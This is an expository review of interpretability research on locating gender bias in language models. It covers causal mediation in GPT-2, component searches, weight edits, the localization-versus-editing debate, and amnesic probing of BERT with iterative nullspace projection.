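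The attention experiments use Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences that test how systems interpret pronouns. One example is *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she*, which the model can continue with *was caring*, if *she* is the nurse, or *was screaming*, if *she* is the farmer. In this case y is the probability of *was screaming* divided by that of *was caring*, and the intervention changes *she* to *he*. The two versions differ only in the pronoun, and a model without gender associations would treat them alike, so the total effect measures bias more directly than it does for the professions.

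For the main results on these two collections, Vig and colleagues dropped every sentence with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This filtering is reasonable for studying how an effect travels through a model, but it inflates the effect's size. The table below gives the average total effects, with the unfiltered Winobias figures for comparison.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias, filtered | Winobias, all | Winogender, filtered | Professions |
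|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | not given | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

With random weights the effects are small, so they must come mostly from training. On Winobias the effects grow with model size, with or without the filter. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate their training text more accurately, including its biases. Filtering matters for the distilled model, a compressed version of GPT-2. The filter kept 61 of 160 sentences, which implies that only about 81 had a positive effect, roughly as many as a model with no consistent bias would produce.

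For the professions, the effect shows no steady trend with model size, although it is by far the largest in the XL model. There is some evidence that the models have learned real stereotypes, because professions that people associated more strongly with one gender tended to have larger effects, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.45 across the models (on a logarithmic scale). On Winobias and Winogender, the correlations between the effect and how gendered the occupations are were only 0.17 to 0.26.

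### How few components match the whole model

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. When Vig and colleagues copied the attention weights of one head at a time, only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had a noticeable indirect effect on Winobias. A model with random weights did not show this pattern.

They then asked how many heads together would match the effect of copying all 144. There are too many possible sets to test, so they used two shortcuts. Top-k selection measures each head once and takes the k heads with the largest separate effects. Greedy selection starts with the best single head, then repeatedly adds whichever head increases the joint effect most. In the shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig and colleagues estimate that, for n heads, top-k selection takes about n evaluations and greedy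 selection about n times k. Choosing ten of the 144 heads therefore takes 144 evaluations with top-k selection and 1,395 with greedy selection. Greedy selection can account for heads that duplicate or reinforce each other, but it never removes a head once it has been added. Mueller and colleagues point out that neither method fully solves the problem of assigning credit to groups of components.

Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. The first six heads chosen by greedy selection came from layers 4 and 5. Across four sizes of GPT-2, 6 to 8 percent of heads were enough on Winobias, and 4 or 5 percent on Winogender.

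These figures make the bias look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Many of the remaining heads reduce the effect, so the joint effect of all heads is a net figure. If four heads contribute 3, 3, 2 and −4, for example, their net effect is 4. The first two alone contribute 6, although the other two also have large effects. The experiment shows that a few heads can produce as much bias as all of them together, but not that disabling those few would leave a model without bias.

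The attention weights give some idea of what the strongest heads do. In the sentence about the nurse and the farmer, head 10 in layer 5 attends from *she* to *nurse* and from *he* to *farmer*, the stereotypical choice in both cases. A second head attends to the words that follow the stereotypical noun, and a third to the other noun. Vig had earlier identified head 10 in layer 5 as one that links pronouns to nouns. It may therefore interpret pronouns in general and carry gender bias because GPT-2 uses stereotypes as one of its cues for doing so. Mueller and colleagues note that attention heads almost always have several functions, as many neurons do, so a large indirect effect does not justify calling a component a "gender bias head".

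Neurons gave a similar result. In GPT-2 small, copying about 4 percent of the neurons, or roughly 400 out of 10,000, had the same effect as copying all of them. Vig and colleagues selected these neurons by top-k in groups of 96, because greedy selection would have taken too long. Of the selected neurons, 57 percent came from the first hidden layer or from the word embedding, the vector that represents each word at the start of the network.

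The earliest layers have a large effect partly because of the experiment's design. A word enters the network only through its embedding, so copying the whole embedding of *man* into the position of *nurse* is the same as changing the word in the text, and must produce the total effect. By the later layers, the positions of *said* and *that* already contain information from *nurse*, which a change at the position of *nurse* no longer alters. The finding that so few neurons within these early layers are enough is more informative, because the design doesn't guarantee it.

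### Do the neurons work together?

Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of copying all neurons at once with the sum of the effects of copying each neuron separately. The difference was very large, and they concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the joint effect.

| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Logarithm of (1 + joint effect) |
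|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

But such a gap can arise even if the neurons act independently, because y is a ratio. Suppose each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.05, regardless of the others. Each has an effect of 0.05 when copied alone, so the individual effects sum to 5. Copying all 100 together multiplies the ratio by 1.05 to the power of 100, or 131.5, so the joint effect is 130.5.

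There is good reason to expect contributions to combine roughly this way. A language model first computes a score for each word, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that components mostly add to the logits, and adding to a word's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other word's. If many neurons made small, independent contributions to the logits, their separate effects would sum to roughly the logarithm in the last column, or somewhat less because the figures are averages over very different sentences. For GPT-2 small, the logarithm is 4.7 and the observed sum is 4.0. The other models fit less closely, but in every model the sum is much closer to the logarithm than to the joint effect, which differs from the sum by a factor of 19 to 78.

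This calculation is approximate because the neurons are not independent mediators. Vig and colleagues observed that a neuron's effect sometimes continues in the neuron with the same index one layer up, so the sum of separate effects may count the same information several times. Still, the figures are weak evidence for synergy. The paper does not compare sums and joint effects on a logarithmic scale, which would be a better test.

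For attention heads, the sum of their separate effects on Winobias differed from their joint effect by only 0.7 to 11.3 percent, and Vig and colleagues inferred that heads work largely independently. The scale of measurement matters here too, because multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer when effects are this small. For example, ten heads that each multiply the ratio by 1.02 have a joint effect of 0.22 and separate effects that sum to 0.20. The contrast between cooperating neurons and independent heads could therefore be largely due to the much larger effects in the professions data. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, also found pairs of heads in GPT-2 small whose joint effect on Winobias differed from the sum, which is why they search for whole sets of components at once.

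### When direct and indirect effects add up to the total

It may seem obvious that the direct and indirect effects should add up to the total effect, but in general they don't. Take an outcome y that depends on an input x and a mediator z:

y = a + bx + cz + dxz

The last term is an interaction: if d is not zero, the influence of the mediator depends on the input. Let x change from 0 to 1, and let this change the mediator from z₀ to z₁. Using plain differences in y, the effects are:

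total effect = b + c(z₁ − z₀) + dz₁

natural direct effect = b + dz₀

natural indirect effect = c(z₁ − z₀)

Subtracting the direct and indirect effects from the total effect leaves d(z₁ − z₀), so the two add up to the total only if there is no interaction or the mediator does not respond to the input. The next table shows three cases in which the mediator changes from 0 to 1.

| Case | b | c | d | Total | Direct | Indirect |
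|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Both routes needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either route enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pearl describes a patient who fits the middle row. The patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug without aspirin does nothing, so there is no natural direct effect. If aspirin alone also does nothing, there is no indirect effect either, even though the treatment works. In the bottom row, each route produces the whole effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to twice the total effect. The middle and bottom rows correspond to the two circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, with the rest of the network as one of the two components.

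Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, in which x goes from 1 back to 0. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. With an interaction, Pearl's formula can give odd results. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) works through a case like the middle row, using smoking, blood pressure and heart disease. By the formula, smoking more harms the heart entirely through blood pressure, while smoking less helps it entirely by other routes. In a language model with strong interactions, the share of bias that a head appears to mediate could likewise depend on whether researchers change *she* to *he* or *he* to *she*.

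In GPT-2, however, the simple sum came close to the total effect, both for the ten heads with the largest indirect effects and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues show that this would follow if copying a head's weights changed y by the same amount in the *she* and *he* sentences. They compared the two changes for every head and every Winobias sentence, after dividing both by the original ratio. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, and explained 78 percent of the variation, so the condition holds well on average but less reliably for a given head and sentence.

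They call the result surprising because GPT-2 is far from linear, but it is less surprising given how small the effects are. Small changes to the input of almost any smooth function have nearly additive results, and the average total effect in GPT-2 small is only 0.25 on the filtered sentences. Experiments on the neurons can't test this further, because copying all of the neurons' values reproduces the result for the *man* sentence exactly. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero by definition.

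In every model except the distilled one, copying all the attention weights had a larger effect than changing the pronoun while holding the weights fixed. Most of the bias on Winobias therefore passes through the attention weights. The rest may come from the pronouns themselves, since *he* may make *was caring* less likely than *she* does, whoever the pronoun refers to.

### Averages, pronouns and other models

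An average of ratios can depend heavily on a few extreme values. If nine sentences have a total effect of 1 and a tenth has an effect of 1,000, the average is about 101. The professions data are prone to this because changing the template alone can change the ratio greatly. With *man* as the subject, *he* was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as probable as *she* across templates.

For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues report an average total effect of 129.36 for stereotypically female professions and 15.16 for stereotypically male ones. They suggest that society stereotypes women's professions more narrowly. But the labels may be reversed. The overall average is 112.28, so the group with the higher figure must supply about 85 percent of the sentences. Excluding words that are gendered by definition, the paper lists 26 stereotypically female professions and 121 male ones, which makes the male group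 the larger, with 82 percent. The same calculation for the other trained models gives the group with the higher figure a share of 81 or 82 percent. Reversed labels would also explain the low figure. GPT-2 may well already prefer *he* after some words on the female list, such as *poet*, *baker* and *photographer*, so changing them to *man* would add little.

The choice of measure can change which parts of a model look important. In experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of the subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 when the outcome was a probability, and by 1.22 when it was a difference between logits. Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with three other measures, including the difference between the two probabilities after scaling them to sum to 1. Larger models still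 had larger effects on Winobias, and the same components generally stood out, but less sharply. The location of the effects therefore seems more reliable than their size.

The main experiments treat gender as binary, but Vig and colleagues also tested a gender-neutral case by replacing each profession with *person* and measuring the probability of *they*. The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four models from distilled to large, and were spread more evenly over the layers. Vig and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2 has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test can hardly establish that, because *they* may be plural. In *The accountant said that they need to pay taxes*, *they* could refer to the accountant's clients.

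All the templates are short and in English, and the researchers changed neurons only at the profession word. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that verbs such as *cried* and *drove* may carry gender associations too, and doubted that the same few components would dominate in more complex sentences. The researchers acknowledge in the conference version that a limited set of templates cannot cover all forms of gender bias.

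Vig and colleagues also tested five other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 can score a continuation word by word, again had a few dominant heads and roughly additive effects on Winobias. In GPT-2's neurons, the effect is greatest in the word embeddings and then drops sharply, but none of the other five models showed this pattern.

The results were mixed for the masked models BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) and the related RoBERTa. These models fill in blanks, so there is no single correct way to compute the probability of a continuation of several words, and Vig and colleagues tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method and not under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. They report that larger versions of the same model generally had larger effects, but under one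 method the effect was 0.81 in the base version of RoBERTa and 0.40 in the large one. On the professions, the effect fell with size in both families, from 3.7 to 1.8 in BERT and from 29.6 to 1.8 in RoBERTa.

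## Later studies of where gender bias sits and whether locating it helps

Vig and colleagues found that a few components carry gender bias in GPT-2, so changing those components might reduce it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes locating components and then changing them as a general method for improving language models. For gender bias, this method rests on three claims that need separate evidence: that a component carries the bias, that changing the component reduces the bias a test measures, and that bias then falls when people use the model for real tasks. Later studies offer much more support for the first claim than for the third.

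### Searching for whole sets of components

Top-k selection, which ranks heads by their separate effects, can miss the best set if heads interact. Greedy selection adds heads one at a time and is slow. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each component with a mask m, which can take any value from 0 to 1:

h_new = (1 − m) · h_own + m · h_other

Here h_own is what the component computes in the current run, and h_other is what it computed for the altered sentence, for example with *he* in place of *she*. A mask of 1 is a full swap, a mask of 0 leaves the component alone, and values in between mix the two. For attention heads, the swapped values are attention weights, as in the 2020 study. Since a small change in a mask produces a small change in the output, the researchers can calculate for all masks at once which way to move them. They minimise:

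1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The effect is the proportional change in the bias ratio when all the masks apply together. Putting the effect in a fraction keeps the first term manageable even if the effect is in the thousands. The second term penalises every component used, so it favours small sets. The third term penalises partial swaps, because m(1 − m) is largest at m = 0.5 and zero at m = 0 and m = 1.

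For a single mask with value m, the two penalties have a combined slope of λ₁ + λ₂(1 − 2m). With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, which the researchers used in one experiment, the slope is zero at m = 0.55. The penalties push masks below 0.55 towards 0 and masks above it towards 1, unless the effect on bias outweighs them. All masks start at 0.5, and the penalties grow during the search so that it doesn't settle too early. After each pass through the data, the researchers count the masks above 0.5 and stop the search once few enough remain.

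The table shows the joint effects on Winogender for three models.

| Model | Share of heads | Best of 1,000 random sets | Top-k | Greedy | Mask search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 10% | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| GPT-2 medium | 40% | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 0.032 | 0.041 | not run | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 0.038 | 0.044 | not run | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 0.326 | 0.450 | not run | 0.366 |
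| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 0.418 | 0.366 | not run | 2.449 |

On GPT-2 medium, the mask search took 1.56 minutes. It was 1.76 times as fast as top-k selection and 229 times as fast as greedy selection. Greedy selection found slightly better sets but was too slow to run on the two newer models.

In GPT-2 medium, better search changes the results only slightly. The best single head has an effect of 0.189, about nine tenths of the effect of 38 greedily selected heads. On Winobias, the best head alone has a slightly larger effect (0.377) than the 38 highest-ranked heads together (0.374). The effect is therefore at least as concentrated as Vig and colleagues reported.

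In Llama-3.2-1B, search matters much more. With 10 percent of heads on Winobias, top-k selection produced an effect of 0.279, less than the best random set (0.322), while the mask search produced 0.752. The largest figures call for caution because Winogender has only 44 sentences here, and Yan and colleagues appear to score each set on the same sentences they used to find it, so the chosen heads may fit peculiarities of those sentences. A few extreme ratios could also explain why the effect jumps from 0.477 with 30 percent of heads to 2.449 with 40 percent.

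A strong joint effect also does not identify a unique set of heads. On Winobias, greedy selection and the mask search each chose 20 percent of GPT-2 small's heads, and their sets had effects of 0.116 and 0.115. Of all the heads that either method chose, only 64 percent were in both sets.

### Do heads and neurons act independently?

Vig and colleagues concluded that attention heads work largely independently. If heads were fully independent, top-k selection, which ranks them one at a time, would find the best set, so how far it falls short roughly measures how much the heads interact. The best search beat top-k selection by at most 17 percent in every size of GPT-2 and in Qwen3-1.7B, but sometimes by a factor of more than six in Llama-3.2-1B.

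The two studies therefore don't conflict about GPT-2, because pairs of heads can reinforce or oppose each other while these interactions roughly cancel out in the total. Treating heads as independent is a fair approximation for GPT-2 and Qwen3-1.7B, but the Llama result shows that independence can't be assumed for other models.

Yan and colleagues describe neurons as highly non-linear, unlike heads. In GPT-2 small, swapping up to 5, 10 and 15 percent of neurons on the professions data gave effects of 146, 1,320 and 8,655. But the natural logarithms of 1 plus these effects rise almost evenly, from 5.0 to 7.2 to 9.1, so the steep growth is weak evidence that neurons act together, as with the 2020 figures.

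The size of these effects is another problem, because replacing the profession with *man* or *woman* has an average effect of only 112 in this model. The search can exceed that because it swaps neurons that push towards the anti-stereotypical pronoun and leaves alone those that push the other way. Yan and colleagues report that about half of the components raise the measure and half lower it. The search produces a combination of activations that corresponds to neither the original sentence nor the altered one, so it may identify the most powerful ways to change a pronoun rather than the neurons that produce bias in ordinary text.

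### Editing the components that tracing identifies

In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to go from locating bias to repairing it. They measured bias as the gap between the probabilities of *he* and *she* after openings such as *The nurse is crying because*. To locate it, they added random noise to the word embeddings, which shrank the gap, and then restored activations to their original values to see how much of the gap returned. Unlike Vig and colleagues' swaps, this procedure, called causal tracing, does not compare two genders.

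In GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, two places stood out: the early MLPs at the last token of the occupation word and the late attention layers at the last word of the prompt. Cai and colleagues infer that the early MLPs add a gender association to *nurse* and that attention later carries it to the position where the model predicts the pronoun.

They then edited the last weight matrix of the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. The aim was to make *he* and *she* equally probable after 299 occupation words while leaving other text alone. The change to each matrix is:

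Δ = (V\*Eᵀ − W₀EEᵀ)(EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

W₀ is the original matrix, E holds its inputs at occupation words, V\* holds the desired outputs for those words, and P represents inputs from other text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. A case where each quantity is a single number, with W₀ = 2, E = 1 and V\* = 0, shows how the formula balances the two aims. If no other text used this input, P would be 0 and Δ would be −2, which changes the output from 2 to the intended 0. If P² is 9, Δ is only −2/10 = −0.2, because a larger edit would disturb the outputs for other text. In a real matrix, the edit can act mainly along directions that occupation words use and other text rarely does.

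Cai and colleagues tested the edit on five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using Winogender, Winobias and the professions data. They report an average bias reduction of 71.4 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for fine-tuning, which means further training on example sentences. The individual scores they give work out to about 59 and 44 percent, so the edit still does better than fine-tuning, but by less than reported. The edit also did less damage to GPT-J, whose accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell from 69.1 percent to 68.6 percent after the edit and to 42.9 percent after fine-tuning.

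To check the location, Cai and colleagues made the same kind of edit in the middle and late layers of three models. On the professions data, GPT-J's gap of 23.4 percentage points fell to 7.5 after the early edit, 12.8 after the middle one and 23.1 after the late one. Editing early layers worked best on every test, though in Llama-13B editing the middle layers worked almost as well, leaving a gap of 10.6 points compared with 9.8. The researchers take the early layers' advantage as proof of the tracing result, but a late edit at the occupation word may fail because attention has already carried the gender association to later words.

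### Is the place where tracing points the best place to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already questioned this step for factual knowledge. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, such as the country in which a university is located. They then inserted a false answer at different layers using ROME, which rewrites one fact by editing one MLP layer. If tracing shows where to edit, the edit for a given fact should work better at layers with larger traced effects.

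Larger traced effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation between traced effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of the reason may be that tracing had little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

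They suggest that a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact in an ordinary run, not where changing the weights would best alter the answer, so a correct tracing result can still be a poor guide to editing.

This objection also limits what the layer comparison by Cai and colleagues can show. They compared averages over three ranges of layers, and Hase and colleagues agree that some layers are better to edit than others. A stronger test would be whether an occupation whose traced effect peaks at layer 4, for example, also responds best to an edit there.

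A successful edit also does not show that the location was right, as Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then shifted those heads' activations towards the values typical of true answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, and worked far better than the same kind of shift at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one. They also trained edits to 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these worked as well as training all the heads together, although none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

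A trained edit can create a behaviour at a place that had little to do with it before, so its success is weak evidence about where the behaviour was originally located. The same caution applies to the edit for gender bias, which also optimises the outputs it inserts. Knowing the location may still help when the edit is simple, as the first comparison suggests. But Wang and Veitch point out that the same activations determine both the selected heads and the simple shift, which could favour those heads.

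*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies directly to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, arguing that the value of locating knowledge depends on the method used to locate it. Methods that look for a strong influence on the output tend to find components that put a known fact into the required form, so a fact edited there can resurface in another form. Fine-tuning the components that look up the fact produced more robust edits. By this argument, the early MLPs would be a sensible place to reduce gender bias if they look up the model's associations with an occupation.

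Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that in 2025 Lee and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to that of Hase and colleagues, this time for unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge. It also points out that using one locating method to check another is circular, since both could be wrong. To avoid this, it introduces a testbed in which researchers set where a model will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data.

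*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trains models on human corrections of mistakes they made while acting as agents. It compares changing only the layers that causal tests had identified with changing all layers. In a Qwen model, the localised version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. Results varied across five model families, and the paper concludes that the benefits of localised editing are real but limited.

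In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared locating gender bias with repairing it in eight models that process both images and text. They asked each model whether a photo showed, for example, a female nurse, and then repeated the question with the wrong gender. During the second run, they replaced the activations of one whole layer with a mixture that took 40 percent from the first run, and measured the change in the model's preference for "yes". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect grew from −0.038 in the first language layer to −0.076 in the last. In InstructBLIP-7B, the location depended on the wording of the question. The vision layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation, but the largest effect when it did not.

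Zhao and colleagues then weakened the MLP weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one layer at a time. Language layer 16 had the second-largest effect of the six, but scaling its weights to 70 percent changed the bias score by only 0.003. The first vision layer's effect was little more than half as large, yet weakening that layer changed the score by 0.183. They report a weak correlation of 0.33 between the two measures, but their published values give a correlation of about −0.18 between the size of the effect and the change in score. Both correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only six layers.

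More fundamentally, the study's measures don't isolate bias. If a photo shows a woman, answering "no" to a question about a male nurse is accurate. The bias score is the average probability that the model answers "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, yet the researchers count an increase as an improvement. They also warn that weakening the vision layers may merely have damaged the model's ability to process images. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether locating gender bias helps repair it.

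### Does bias fall in ordinary use?

The tests by Cai and colleagues measure the probabilities of two pronouns after short prompts that often contain the occupation words the edit targeted. They don't show whether the edited models would write less stereotyped text or treat people more equally in a task such as screening job applicants.

Some evidence suggests that bias in word prediction carries over to other tasks. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected which occupation each model linked to it. They did this first with the models' raw word probabilities and then with multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model.

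A correlation shows that the same occupations lean the same way, but the bias can still differ in strength. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers switched to questions. None of the several bias-reducing prompts they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. They suggest correcting bias in the underlying model instead, but did not test this.

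Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, is another proposed remedy. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and a correct answer such as "Cannot be determined".

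The effect of reasoning varied widely. On BBQ, a standard test of social bias, it raised the share of correct answers from 43.2 to 76.1 percent in Llama3-8B. On StereoSet, another bias test, it lowered the share from 78.4 to 69.0 percent in Qwen2.5-32B. In QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, the share on StereoSet stayed at 63.9 percent, but the preference for stereotypical over anti-stereotypical answers doubled from 0.348 to 0.696 on a scale from −1 to 1.

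Pearman and colleagues compared how much each attention head in three of the models attended to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words. When a model gave a biased answer, certain clusters of heads attended more to the words of that answer. Chain-of-thought prompting made attention more balanced overall, but MLP probes could usually still predict the model's answer from its activations, even in layers with little biased attention. They conclude that the prompt has only a superficial effect and that gender bias remains in the activations.

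The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the experiments changed only the prompt and never intervened on an activation. The heads may influence the answer, or their attention may reflect an answer already computed elsewhere in the model. The probes show only that the model's answer can be decoded, not that the model uses an encoding of gender. Swapping the attention weights of these heads between runs with and without reasoning would be a more direct test.

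Pearman and colleagues also analysed more than 27,000 written chains of reasoning and found openly biased statements only in responses to SocioEconomicQA, the one set of questions published after the models' training data ended. They suspect that the models had learned to respond cautiously to the older tests. If so, a model could score well on a familiar test and still give biased answers to new questions.

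## Removing grammatical information from BERT: the first amnesic probing study

Vig and colleagues swapped activations in GPT-2, which requires two inputs that differ in the property being studied. *Nurse* and *man* provide such a contrast for gender, but many grammatical properties have no good pair. Replacing a verb with a noun, for example, changes the sentence's meaning and usually makes it ungrammatical. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by deleting a property from BERT's activations.

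If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, it should make more errors once that information is removed. The method makes sense only for a property that a probe can decode, so each experiment begins with an ordinary probe.

In the main experiments, Elazar and colleagues edited the activations after the last of BERT's 12 layers, so the edit could affect only the final step, which converts the last activation into word probabilities. These experiments therefore test whether that step uses a property. Earlier layers may still use the property even if the result is negative.

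### Iterative nullspace projection

The removal method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors and classifiers. It begins with a linear probe for the property and disables that probe by deleting the part of each activation h that lies along the probe's direction w:

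h_new = h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is x = (2, 1). Then ‖w‖² is 1 and w·x is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). The product of w and this new activation is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same edit makes the product zero for every other word, so the probe now gives all words the same label.

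The nullspace of w is the set of all vectors whose product with w is zero. In this example, it is the line through (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The edit moves each activation to the nearest point on that line, so it disables the probe with the smallest possible change to the activation.

Disabling one probe may not remove the property, because another direction may also predict it. For example, the projection moves an activation of (−1, 2) to (−1.6, 1.2), which is on the same line as (0.8, −0.6) but on the other side of zero. If nouns tended to end up on one side and verbs on the other, a second probe could still tell them apart. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the edited activations, projects them onto that probe's nullspace, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe scored within one percentage point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always choosing the most common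 label.

In the two-dimensional example, a second projection would turn every activation into (0, 0), erasing the property along with everything else. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so INLP can remove more directions before nothing is left. But a probe for a property with many labels has one direction per label, and each round can remove all of them. Coarse parts of speech have 12 labels, and INLP needed 22 rounds, so it removed 264 directions.

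Deleting hand-picked directions would remove less of the information than INLP does. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors by deleting ten directions, each the difference between a pair such as *he* and *she*, and a linear classifier could still recover gender with 80.7 percent accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, its accuracy was only 54.4 percent.

### What the two controls rule out

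A large edit may worsen BERT's predictions regardless of what information it removes. The random-direction control measures this general damage by deleting as many randomly chosen directions as INLP does. If random removal does as much harm as INLP, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property. But the control doesn't match the size of INLP's edit. As in *CausalGym*, the edits along random directions may be smaller, which could explain some of the extra damage from INLP.

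INLP may also remove features that merely correlate with the property. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing the role may remove some information about position. Elazar and colleagues tested for this with a gold-label control, which they call the selectivity control. They attached 32 numbers to each edited activation to represent the correct label, and trained these numbers and an enlarged output step while the rest of BERT stayed fixed. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, INLP must have removed something else that BERT needed.

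Some of the recovery may come from retraining alone, which weakens it as evidence. Adding the labels and retraining raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when the activations are intact, and the study reports no run that retrains the output without the labels.

Elazar and colleagues also tried removing the arbitrary labels that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign to words. They consider this control unsuitable because it removes information about word identity, which obviously harms word prediction. Removing the arbitrary labels did more damage than removing random directions, but less than removing the real grammatical labels. So part of the damage from removing a grammatical property may come from losing information about individual words.

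### Results when BERT can see the word

The study covers six properties. Coarse parts of speech are categories such as noun and verb, and fine parts of speech divide these into 45 classes. Dependency labels give a word's relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Named-entity labels mark the names of things such as people and places. The last two properties are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

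In the first experiment, BERT received each full sentence, including the word it had to predict, and got about 94 percent of words right. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Majority rate | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
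| Fine parts of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase beginnings | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase ends | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Coarse parts of speech provide the clearest evidence that BERT uses grammatical information. Removing them lowered word accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by only 4.5. Giving the altered model the gold labels raised its accuracy to 97.3 percent, about as high as an intact model reaches with the same labels. Named entities show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a loss of 10.9 points compared with 1.4 for random removal.

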